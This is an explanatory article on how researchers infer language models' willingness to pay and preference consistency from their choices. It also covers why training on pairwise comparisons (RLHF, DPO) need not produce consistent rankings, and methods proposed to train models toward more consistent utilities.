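The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every comparison of this kind that the researchers could score. They also responded strongly to the tax, voting yes 0% and 8% of the time at $3,000. However, Alexander and Kling asked only the four older models for a maximum, so their results do not show whether the newest models' stated prices would match their votes. The newest models' values were about four and six times the human averages.

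### Prices inferred from choices

The votes give a price because the tax varies while the policy stays the same. When options differ in several ways at once, researchers can use a logit model to infer a price for each feature. They write the utility of a hotel room as a weighted sum:

u = (weight on view × view) + (weight on floor × floor) + … − (weight on price × price)

The willingness to pay for a view is the price increase that would exactly cancel its benefit:

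willingness to pay for a view = weight on view / weight on price

Suppose a harbour view adds 0.5 to a room's utility and every extra HK$100 subtracts 0.25. The view is then worth HK$200. If it costs HK$100 extra, the room with the view has 0.25 more utility than the room without it, and the model chooses that room 56% of the time. Doubling all the weights would raise this to 62%, but the view would still be worth HK$200 because the ratio of the weights would be the same.

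Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, used this method with Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They combined six features and five prices into 480 possible rooms, paired the rooms at random, and had each model choose one room from each of the 240 pairs on a user's behalf. The features come from Masiero, Heo and Pan (2015), who estimated what people would pay for rooms in a Hong Kong hotel.

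The table shows some of the values in Hong Kong dollars (HK$100 is about US$13). The first figure in each cell comes from the original order of the rooms and the second from the reverse order:

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
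| Guest smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

All three models valued the club and free cancellation more than people did, and the view less, whichever room came first. This broad pattern is fairly stable, but individual values can change a lot with the order. GPT-4o's value for the view tripled, though some of that change may be estimation error, because the weight on the view was not statistically significant in the original order.

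Reusens and colleagues also rewrote the room descriptions in three ways without changing the features. Gemini's values changed little, GPT-4o's changed more, and Llama's changed most, with some becoming negative. Ten runs at a temperature of 0.7 showed the same differences between the models. Pooling these runs gave values similar to those at temperature zero, so sampling adds variation but does not seem to shift the average much.

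Longer descriptions had a larger effect. The original prompt explained that the club included breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, and removing this explanation roughly halved the value of club access for all three models. When the researchers added two sentences about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the harbour view, its value almost doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two.

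The researchers warn that hotels could exploit this. The warning is reasonable for the sunsets, because a guest could expect them from a harbour view anyway. But breakfast is worth money, so a user who doesn't know the club includes it should pay less for access. The drop in the club's value is therefore weaker evidence of inconsistency than the paraphrase results are.

### When the ratio breaks down

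The method needs a model that gives some weight to both price and features. Reusens and colleagues left out several smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Problems among these models included always choosing the first room, making choices that the features barely explained, and appearing to prefer higher prices.

Instructions about the user can cause similar problems in larger models. In one version of the prompt, the user was on a business trip, and their employer was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. For Gemini, the implied value of club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562. It rose to HK$12,730 for GPT-4o and HK$9,746 for Llama.

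These figures come from dividing by the weight a model puts on price, so they become enormous when the model almost ignores price and that weight is close to zero. Gemini's choices cannot show that it would spend HK$92,562 on breakfast and cocktails, because no two rooms in the experiment differed by more than HK$1,600. Ignoring the price is also a sensible way to follow the instruction.

In another version, the user was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible. Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, so its choices didn't show how much it valued the features. GPT-4o and Llama chose the cheaper room more than 95% of the time, and some of the dollar values inferred from their choices became negative. These negative values probably reflect a few unusual choices more than a dislike of features such as harbour views.

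### How sharply a model chooses and which way it leans

*PriceBench* applies the same method to many more models. Its 3,600 tasks use 179 real hotels in New York. The 28 models, run at temperature zero, made every choice twice, with the hotels listed in a different order each time. Five models booked the hotel listed first in 88% to 100% of cases, which left too little information to infer their preferences.

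*PriceBench* separates two properties that a model's weights on price and quality combine. Decisiveness is how closely the model's choices follow the features of the hotels, and a decisive model has large weights on both price and quality. Lean is how the model trades quality against price. The benchmark measures it as the willingness to pay for one extra point on a ten-point guest review score.

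More capable models tended to be more decisive, with a correlation of 0.63 across 18 models. This agrees with what Mazeika and colleagues found for choices between outcomes. But capability had no clear relation to the dollar value a model placed on an extra review point. That value was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. Across the 20 models with reliable estimates, it ranged from $68 for Gemma 2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. Given the same choices between two hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

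The dollar values depend on how price enters the formula. *PriceBench* uses the natural logarithm of the price, so a 10% increase has the same effect on a cheap room as on an expensive one. The willingness to pay then depends on the price of the room, and the benchmark calculates it at $250:

willingness to pay = (weight on review score / weight on log price) × $250

In one set of tasks, GPT-5.4 Mini's weights were 3.69 and 4.34, which gives a rate of about $212 for small improvements. For a full point, the price increase that cancels the benefit is $250 × (e^(3.69/4.34) − 1), or about $335. For Phi-4 Mini, the same calculation gives about $18,000, more than ten times the price of the most expensive room in the study. The models rank in the same order under both formulas, but high dollar values are hard to take literally.

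Using the plain dollar price instead of its logarithm also produces nearly the same ranking (a correlation of 0.97), although the gap between the highest and lowest values doubles. Of the 21 models that clearly avoided high prices, the logarithm and the plain dollar price each fit ten better, and one was a tie. The ten that the logarithm fit better respond roughly to percentage differences in price. The hotel questions of Ford and colleagues, who tested other models, assume that every dollar counts the same, so they would suit such models poorly.

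*PriceBench* compares its model values with estimates from hotel markets and real bookings. In most of those estimates, a review point is worth between $0 and $61 for a $250 room. The lowest model value is $68, and the median is $269. The comparison is inexact because some of the human figures measure how reviews affect the prices hotels charge, and because people, unlike the models, have to search for hotels and spend their own money. Still, the high median suggests that many models would book more expensive rooms than their users would.

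### Changes of format and larger choice sets

The benchmark repeats some tasks with six models in four other formats. One presents the hotels as structured data (JSON), and another moves the price to the top of each description. A third tells the model that it is booking for a value-conscious client, and the fourth lets it reason in writing before it answers. The table shows the value of an extra review point:

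| Model | Original | Structured data | Price first | Client | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | $70 | $43 | $98 | $215 | $37 |
| Qwen3 4B | $128 | $203 | $134 | $150 | $56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $209 | $228 | $241 | $632 | not run |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $212 | $253 | $173 | $427 | $176 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $462 | $619 | $465 | $748 | $281 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,020 | no estimate | $1,406 | $1,063 | $147 |

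*PriceBench* concludes that the format changes the dollar values and how sharply a model chooses, but not which way it leans. The table doesn't support the claim about lean. Dividing one weight by the other removes the effect of sharpness, so a fall from $1,020 to $147 must be a change in lean. The benchmark's appendix also reports that the lean changed in the client and reasoning formats.

The direction of each preference mostly stayed the same. The models favoured better reviews in every format and lower prices in all but one case, where Phi-4 Mini ignored the price of hotels presented as structured data. The ranking of the models was also similar, though less so with reasoning (a correlation of 0.70 across five models).

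Reasoning lowered the value of a review point for all five models that used it. It also narrowed the difference between the highest and lowest values from 15-fold to eightfold. A company that measures a booking agent's preferences with reasoning turned off could therefore get the wrong figure if it deploys the agent with reasoning turned on.

The client format raised the value of a review point for all six models. This is surprising if "value-conscious" means looking for a bargain, but it could also mean wanting good quality for the money. A user who wants a cheap room should probably say so plainly, as in the prompt about the student.

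*PriceBench* also tested whether weights inferred from pairwise choices predict choices from longer lists. In 300 new tasks with five hotels each, models chose the hotel with the highest predicted utility 42% to 52% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The weights therefore partly predict choices from longer lists, but their size changed. The weight on price fell from 5.71 to 3.49 for Gemma 2 9B and rose from 1.59 to 2.61 for Qwen3 4B.

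These tasks do not directly test independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the five-hotel lists were new rather than made by adding hotels to pairs the model had already judged.

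## What training on comparisons does to a model's own choices

Companies train most assistants partly on comparisons like the ones researchers use to test them. An annotator reads two answers to a prompt and marks the better one. This method guarantees a single ranking only among answers to the same prompt, so a model trained on many such judgments need not learn a single ranking of everything it could recommend.

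### One score for each answer

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Engineers first train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). For each pair of answers that an annotator compared, the training loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. With rewards in place of utilities, it gives the predicted probability that an annotator would pick the chosen answer. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer's reward is 1 higher than the rejected answer's, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower. Training adjusts the network in small steps to reduce the average loss.

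In the second stage, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the assistant close to the model it started from. If π_ref is the starting model's probability for an answer, the ideal result of this stage is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

If two thirds of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the reward gap between the answers is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the fully trained assistant gives A about 1,000 times as often as B. A modest majority among annotators can therefore lead the assistant to choose A almost every time, although real training usually stops before reaching this theoretical optimum.

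Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss as a reward model but replaces each reward with β log(π/π_ref), which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. Suppose β is 1, and training raises the chosen answer's probability from 10% to 15% and lowers the rejected one's from 20% to 10%. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5), or 75%.

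Both methods give each answer to a prompt a single number, so the resulting ranking cannot contain a cycle, even if the annotators' judgments do. If annotators chose A over B, B over C and C over A equally often, the loss would be lowest when all three answers had the same reward. A reward model also scores each answer separately, so a third answer cannot change the gap between the first two. For a given prompt, its scores satisfy transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives by construction.

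### A new question is a new prompt

When a shopper asks an assistant to choose between headphones A and B, the headphones are in the prompt, and the possible answers are "A" and "B". A question about another pair is a different prompt with its own rewards:

| Prompt | Rewards |
|---|---|
| A or B? | "A" 1, "B" 0 |
| B or C? | "B" 1, "C" 0 |
| C or A? | "C" 1, "A" 0 |

Each row contains a consistent ranking, but an assistant trained on these rewards would choose in a cycle. The loss never compares rewards from two different prompts, so it does not penalise the cycle if the rewards fit the labels. For the same reason, it does not penalise inconsistencies that appear when a seller adds a decoy to the list or when the shopper asks for a price instead of a choice.

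Rewards can be meaningfully compared only within a single prompt. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that adding a constant to every reward for one prompt leaves the ranking of possible assistants unchanged. So a reward of 5 for an answer to one prompt and 3 for an answer to another does not show that the first answer is better.

Training may still produce more consistency than the loss requires. The same network handles every prompt, so training on one question also changes the answers to similar ones. If annotators have steady tastes and the data cover many related questions, the assistant could learn those tastes and apply them throughout. However, the comparisons are usually about the quality of an answer. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives typical examples, such as which of two poems is better or which explanation is clearer. An assistant's choices between flights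 or headphones probably depend mostly on how it generalises from other material.

### Training a model on pairs of portfolios

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) provides the closest test of this argument. The researchers gave 12 assistants, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, choices between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. The models answered with one letter and no reasoning. For open-weight models, the researchers read the scores behind that letter directly.

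They also added a third portfolio that was worse than both others and measured the change D in the log-odds between the original two. Their independence index is

index = 2 / (1 + e^|D|)

which is 1 if nothing changes and 0.54 if the log-odds change by 1.

The models ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. Yet when a model chose A over B and B over C, it nearly always chose A over C. The lowest rate was 85.7%, for Claude Haiku 4.5, and four models never formed a cycle. So the assistants kept to a ranking across separate prompts, although the comparison loss does not require it. The strength of their preferences, however, depended on the choice set. The ranking may be easy to maintain here because each portfolio has only two numbers to weigh.

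Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow a formula with a chosen attitude to risk:

value = return − w × (return² + standard deviation²)

For example, one portfolio might have a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 50%. When w is 0.0001, their values are 5.99 and 11.74, so the riskier portfolio is better. When w is 0.0045, they are 5.39 and 0.10, so the safer one is better. For each training pair, the researchers multiplied the difference in value by a scale factor to get a target for the model's log-odds, and penalised the distance from that target.

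An early version of the training concentrated on these two-option gaps. A later version added several penalties, including one for changing the gap between two portfolios when a worse third one appears. Both versions reproduced the intended attitudes to risk on new pairs, but they differed on independence:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Triples without a cycle | Independence index | Shift in points of return |
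|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 99.4% | 0.92 | 4.2 |
| Two-option gaps, w = 0.0045 | 99.9% | 0.59 | 1.3 |
| Two-option gaps, w = 0.0001 | 100% | 0.36 | 2.1 |
| Added penalties, w = 0.0045 | 95.8% | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| Added penalties, w = 0.0001 | 100% | 0.95 | 0.1 |

As expected from the argument, training on two-option gaps taught the model to rank pairs almost perfectly, but adding a third portfolio still changed its preferences.

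The index makes the early version look worse than it was, though. Fine-tuning made the model respond 17 to 19 times as strongly to a difference in value, so the same distortion in value moves the log-odds much further. The last column corrects for this by converting the index back into log-odds and dividing by the model's estimated scale. The correction is approximate because the published index is an average. On this measure, the worse portfolio initially had as much influence as 4.2 percentage points of expected return. Training on two-option gaps reduced that influence but did not remove it.

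Buchanan and Foster note that their method differs from training on human comparisons. Their targets specify exactly how strong each preference should be, whereas a comparison label only indicates which answer is better. If exact targets for pairs did not produce independence, comparison labels alone are unlikely to do so. The evidence comes from one small model and one kind of choice.

### Base models and assistants

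Another way to study training is to compare a base model with the assistant built from it, as *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) did for three model families that are now old. The paper tested decoys with frying pans, phones, cars and houses, each described by a price and a quality rating. Its bias score is the target's share of choices with a decoy present minus its share without one, so a score of 0.20 means the decoy raised the target's share by 20 percentage points.

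They also tested the certainty effect. In one question, a model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In another, both chances are four times as high, so the choice is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Someone who maximises average utility must choose the same prize both times, but people often switch to the $3,000 when it becomes certain.

| Model | Training | Decoy, expensive target | Decoy, cheap target | Certainty effect |
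|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | Base | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instructions | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and RLHF | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| T5 | Base | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instructions | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning and RLHF introduce or amplify human-like biases. The certainty effect results support this in all three families, although the difference between T5 and Flan-T5 was not statistically significant. The decoy results are mixed, since only three of the eight scores for tuned models are positive. Flan-T5 scored −0.18 partly because it chose the expensive target nearly every time without a decoy, so the target's share had little room to rise. When the decoy was added, Flan-T5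 switched some of its choices to the even more expensive decoy.

The original DaVinci almost always chose the last option, so its negative scores do not show a preference. A model that ignores price and quality cannot show a real decoy effect. Instruction tuning may therefore have made decoys affect the models' choices simply by teaching the models to compare the products.

The scoring method could also explain some of the difference. The researchers scored the base models by the probability of each listed answer, but scored the tuned models by the text they generated. When the researchers added example questions to the prompt to show the format, the certainty effect in base Mistral rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as in Mistral Instruct without examples. Base Mistral may already have had the bias, but the other base models' scores stayed low with examples, so format is not a general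 explanation.

The ladder experiment of Ajayi and colleagues suggests the opposite, since far fewer curves passed for GLM-4.5's base model than for the assistant with reasoning off (10.1% against 79.5%). Here too, the scoring makes the gap hard to interpret. A fall from 99.2% to 99.1% would show up in the base model's token probabilities, but the assistant's 20 answers would probably give 100% at both points, so its curve would pass. Post-training may have made the model much more consistent, but the two figures cannot show by how much.

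### Decisive choices that still depend on context

Post-training could make a model more decisive, reduce its cycles and strengthen its context effects all at once. Suppose the log-odds of choosing A over B are a scale factor times the difference in their values. Without a decoy, A is worth 0.1 more than B. A decoy changes the comparison so that B is worth 0.1 more than A. These are the shares of choices between A and B that go to A:

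| Scale | Without the decoy | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 4 | 60% | 40% |

The decoy changes value by the same amount in both rows, but it shifts the more decisive model's choices by 20 percentage points instead of 5. With a larger scale, sampling also reverses fewer of the model's pairwise choices, so a test that takes one answer per pair will find fewer cycles. Such a test can't detect any response to a third option because it uses only pairs.

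Buchanan and Foster saw this combination when they trained three copies of Llama at different scales, with w at 0.0001 and the added penalties. None of the copies formed a cycle, but the independence index was 0.95 at a scale of 1, 0.86 at 2 and 0.50 at 4. Multiplying the shift at the first scale by four would have lowered the index only to about 0.80, so the worse portfolio's influence on value seems to have grown as well.

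A decisive model may look less sensitive to context when options differ greatly in value, because its choice is already close to certain. Results for position are consistent with this. Across seven open-weight models, position decided none of the choices between two portfolios when one had both a higher return and a lower risk, 14% when the choice involved a trade-off between return and risk, and 42% when the portfolios were designed to be about equally good. A study that uses options of similar value may therefore find strong context effects in a model that seems very consistent on a mixed list.

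### Separating comparisons from the rest of post-training

A difference between a base model and the assistant built from it shows the combined effect of every change made between the two. Besides training on comparisons, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and often reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code. They may also change the prompt template, which marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins.

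Flan-T5 and Mistral Instruct had only instruction tuning, so comparison data cannot explain their higher scores. The step from DaVinci-002 to DaVinci-003 is more relevant because it added RLHF. The certainty effect rose from 0.24 to 0.67, and the decoy score for cheap targets rose from −0.08 to 0.08. But these are only two commercial models, and they may also differ in other ways.

A better experiment would start from one model that had finished supervised fine-tuning. One copy would train on comparisons, and another for equally long on the chosen answers alone. Researchers would test both copies with the same prompts and scoring. A third copy, trained on the same pairs with randomly reversed labels, would show how much of the change came from the annotators' preferences rather than the training procedure.

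### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison label records which answer is better but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum contrast an answer that corrects dangerous medical advice with one that fixes a spelling mistake, though each counts as one win.

There is a proof that no training method can always find the best assistant if it uses only labels for which of two responses is better. Suppose one assistant is better on a medical question and another is better on a poem. Two developers agree about both comparisons, but one cares more about the medical question and the other about the poem. Their labels are identical, so any method will produce the same assistant for both developers, and one of them would have preferred the other assistant.

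These trade-offs also occur in practice. In one DPO training run, the average loss fell, but 27 of 100 held-out examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

The Bradley–Terry formula infers the strength of a preference from how often annotators agree, but they can agree just as often about a small improvement as a large one. Nearly everyone would choose both the corrected spelling and the safe medical advice, so the formula would assign the two improvements the same size. Most datasets also contain only one judgment per pair, so they don't show how often annotators agree.

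Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that unlimited and error-free comparisons would not help. The following example uses the structure of one of theirs, with numbers for how useful each style of answer is:

| Question | Direct answer | Answer with checks | Exhaustive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First easy question | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second easy question | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
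| Hard question | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Total usefulness | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Rivals beaten in comparisons | 4 | 3 | 2 |

If the assistant cannot tell easy questions from hard ones, it has to use one style for all three, and answers with checks are the most useful overall. Standard RLHF favours the style that beats the most rivals, which is the direct answer. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any comparison-based method, there is some goal for which the best achievable usefulness can exceed the actual result by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number of strategies available to the model. This is a worst-case result and does not measure how much a typical assistant loses.

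Another experiment tested whether comparisons penalise answers that go back over earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the annotator, compared two correct answers to each of 50 reasoning questions and usually preferred the one that did not. Human annotators might choose differently.

Some earlier results were more optimistic because they assumed that annotators make more mistakes when two answers are close. How often annotators choose an answer can then reveal how strongly they prefer it, but only if the relationship between frequency and strength is known. Zhao and colleagues consider a version in which the chance of choosing an answer is its usefulness divided by the total usefulness of both. If the two answers have usefulness 2 and 1, annotators choose the more useful one 67% of the time. They also do so 67% of the time if the values are 0.2 and 0.1, although the difference is a tenth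 as large.

### Training on prices instead of choices

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgments, and the annotators reported that each took about 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. If w is now the stated amount for moving from answer y to answer y′, the new loss is

loss = ( r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w )²

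The training target is a reward gap equal to the stated dollar amount, so an improvement worth $5 counts five times as much as one worth $1.

In a simplified test, annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts and said which model they preferred overall. A method trained on prices selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the method trained on prices selected the preferred model 91.7% of the time, and DPO 33.3%. This is good evidence that the prices contained useful information about strength of preference.

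Full training of a model with 7 billion parameters gave weaker results. The price-trained model favoured the better answer on 51.6% of held-out pairs, against 51.1% for DPO. When pairs with larger stated amounts counted for more, it scored 56.7% against DPO's 52.8%. It did worse than DPO on differences of style, at 55.6% against 66.7%, which fits the intended shift towards important improvements. Its win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 3.8% to 5.9%.

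The prices were hypothetical, and people's prices can contradict their choices, as the experiments with gambles showed. Asking annotators for the value of a change from one answer to another may reduce this problem, because they see both answers at once, as they do in a choice. The method also assumes, as the checks of Ford and colleagues do, that every dollar counts the same. No set of rewards can match amounts that would fail their path check.

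Developers can also collect information that is less demanding to provide. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* keeps ties and judgments such as "slightly better", which ordinary training discards. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses similar graded labels and learns from the data how large a reward gap each grade should imply. Zhao and colleagues cite a result that adding a few numerical ratings to the comparisons can keep the worst-case loss below a fixed factor.

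Comparisons teach an assistant which answer is better but provide little direct training in how much better it is. This could help explain why the dollar amounts that models state agree less well than their rankings. No one has tested this explanation by comparing the prices stated by otherwise identical models trained on data with and without information about strength of preference.

### Annotators who disagree

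A single reward also hides differences between people. If 60% of annotators prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, the reward gap is 0.41. The gap would be the same if every annotator were nearly indifferent and chose the short answer 60% of the time. The assistant should find out which kind of user it is talking to in the first case, but in the second it hardly matters which answer it gives.

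*Distortion of AI Alignment* studies the first case by giving each user a separate Bradley–Terry model. It measures a method by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. Standard RLHF and DPO fit one set of preferences to everyone, so they may not satisfy users even on average. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for answers that hold up well against any competing answers, achieves the best possible worst-case ratio. The limits that Zhao and colleagues describe are a separate problem, because they remain when all annotators agree.

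Disagreement among annotators could also make an assistant inconsistent across prompts. Suppose annotators are split evenly between the three rankings in Condorcet's problem, so that two thirds prefer phone A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If they judged the three phones as answers to one prompt, all three would get the same reward. But if the training data contain three separate prompts, each asking which of two phones to buy, each prompt has its own majority. With β at 0.1 and an even starting point, the ideal assistant would follow each majority about 99.9% of the time. Its choices would form a nearly certain cycle, although every annotator has a consistent ranking. Sampling an annotator's ranking for each answer would keep the three win rates at 67%.

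## Training models to be more consistent

Ordinary comparison data rank answers to the same prompt, so developers who want answers to agree across prompts have to train for that separately. Some researchers clean the comparisons before training, and others retrain a model towards a chosen set of utilities. A 2026 proposal would penalise a model for contradicting itself, without using human judgments.

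### Cleaning the comparisons

In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested ten models, all now old, on judgments such as which of two summaries is more coherent and which of two events came first. They measured transitivity as the share of random groups of five items in which a model's pairwise judgments contained no cycle. Only 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers for five items fit a ranking, so random answers would score about 12%.

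Their second measure, commutativity, is the share of pairs for which the model picks the same winner regardless of which option comes first. The third, negation invariance, is the share for which the model picks the other option when the question is reversed, for example from which summary is more coherent to which is less coherent.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. When comparing summaries, Mistral 7B scored 95.1% for transitivity, 59.9% for commutativity and 51.2% for negation invariance. Position bias can raise transitivity. For example, if an experimenter shows every pair in the order of a single list, a judge that always picks the first item makes perfectly transitive choices.

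Asking the models to reason in writing made all ten less transitive when comparing summaries. Liu and colleagues suspect that the extra text led the models to judge different pairs by different standards. Newer models with a reasoning setting have mostly been more consistent with it on, so this result may not apply to them.

The training method, REPAIR, starts with people's comparisons of summaries. For each summary, the researchers subtract its losses from its wins and divide by the number of comparisons, so three wins and one loss give a score of 0.5. They rank the summaries of a text by this score and generate every comparison the ranking implies. The new comparisons reverse any judgment in which an annotator preferred the lower-scoring summary.

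The original comparisons contained few cycles, so the researchers first reversed 10% of the labels at random. They then trained three copies of Llama 3 8B and tested them on 200 new cases:

| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Commutativity | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
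| Cleaned comparisons | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Cleaned comparisons and opposite questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Training on the noisy comparisons produced most of the gain in transitivity and commutativity. Cleaning the data added about three points to each, and part of that may come from having more data, because the cleaned set contained 30,900 comparisons and the noisy set 14,800. The benefit of cleaning could be even smaller with real annotators, because the original comparisons scored 98.4% for transitivity before the researchers added noise.

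Cleaning also assumes that a cycle is a mistake. If annotators are split evenly between the three rankings in Condorcet's problem, the cycle accurately reflects the group's preferences, and removing it hides a real disagreement. Among later methods, ELSPR, which Chawla and colleagues cite, removes cyclic comparisons from the training data of model judges, while *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) keeps cycles and models the transitive and cyclic parts of preferences separately.

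### Retraining towards chosen utilities

The researchers who fitted utilities to 500 outcomes also tried to replace a model's utilities with more acceptable ones, using the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly as the target. For each question about two outcomes, they had Llama 3.3 70B vote as each of six simulated Americans. The citizens' ages, jobs, incomes and other details came from census data, and the researchers assigned each citizen a political party at random.

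If p is the share of votes for outcome A, the training loss is

loss = −p ln P(A) − (1 − p) ln P(B)

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the trained model answers A or B. If four of the six citizens vote for A, the loss is lowest when the model answers A 67% of the time. The target therefore includes how divided the citizens were, which a simple majority label would leave out. A second penalty keeps the model's internal activity on ordinary text close to what it was before.

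The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,196 questions and tested it on 2,550 others. On the test questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The new preferences therefore carried over to new questions, but the test probably included few new outcomes, because all the questions drew on the same 373 outcomes and each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average.

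Open questions were a harder test because the model could answer in its own words. It named the option with its highest fitted utility 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% of the time afterwards. The researchers describe this behaviour as mostly preserved, but we would also expect a fall if some of the open answers had not followed the new utilities.

Training a model to match targets makes it consistent only if the targets are consistent with each other. Each question went to a different group of six citizens, and votes from different groups may not follow a single ranking. Buchanan and Foster avoided this problem when training Llama on portfolios by calculating every target from one formula.

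### Penalising contradictions

In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes a way to train for consistency without choosing a target. It uses tests that economists developed for shoppers. Suppose an assistant has $20 a week to spend on an office's coffee and tea, and prices change between the two weeks:

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Basket bought for $20 | Cost of the other week's basket |
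|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 8 coffees, 4 teas | $16 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 4 coffees, 8 teas | $16 |

In week 1, the assistant could have bought the second basket and kept $4, so its choice implies that it prefers the first basket. In week 2, it could have bought the first basket and kept $4, which implies the opposite preference. If more coffee and tea are always better, no fixed utilities can explain both purchases.

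The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of purchases. If the choices imply that one basket is at least as good as another, the buyer must never choose the second when the first costs less. Afriat's 1967 theorem shows that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function explains all of them. A model that satisfies GARP therefore passes every other test of utility maximisation on the same purchases.

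The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious a violation is. To compute it, we reduce the budget to a fraction of its original size and ignore any alternative that costs more than the reduced budget. The index is the largest fraction at which the contradiction disappears. In the example, each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget. The contradiction remains at any fraction above 80% and disappears at exactly 80%, where neither basket is strictly cheaper than the reduced budget. The index is therefore 0.8, and the penalty is 1 minus the index, or 0.2.

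Another measure of the violation is the money a trader could make from it. The trader could buy the first basket at week 2's prices for $16 and sell it to the assistant at week 1's prices for $20. Buying the second basket at week 1's prices and selling it at week 2's would bring the total profit to $8. This kind of measure is positive whenever the axiom fails, whereas the efficiency index can miss a violation if a rejected basket costs exactly the whole budget. Andrews shows that drawing the prices at random avoids this problem. However, profit measures can jump when a purchase changes only slightly, which may make them less suitable for training.

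These calculations need only the model's own purchases and the prices, which software can generate, so no person has to decide whether coffee is better than tea. Researchers could also describe the same budget in several ways and treat the answers as purchases by a single buyer, so that the penalty covers inconsistencies caused by wording.

The proposal also includes a test for choices under uncertainty. A model would divide money between assets that pay off in different circumstances, and the test would check whether one set of probabilities and one utility function could explain all the model's choices.

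### Which parts researchers have tried

*Revealed Rationality* does not report a training experiment, though the test itself is better established. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to spend in four areas, including food and investments. The average efficiency index was above 0.997 in each area, higher than for people in similar experiments. However, the study used only two goods at a time and relatively few budgets, and a simple rule, such as always spending half the money on each good, would score a perfect 1.

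Some newer methods of training on comparisons relax the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports finding no study that checked whether the resulting models satisfy GARP.

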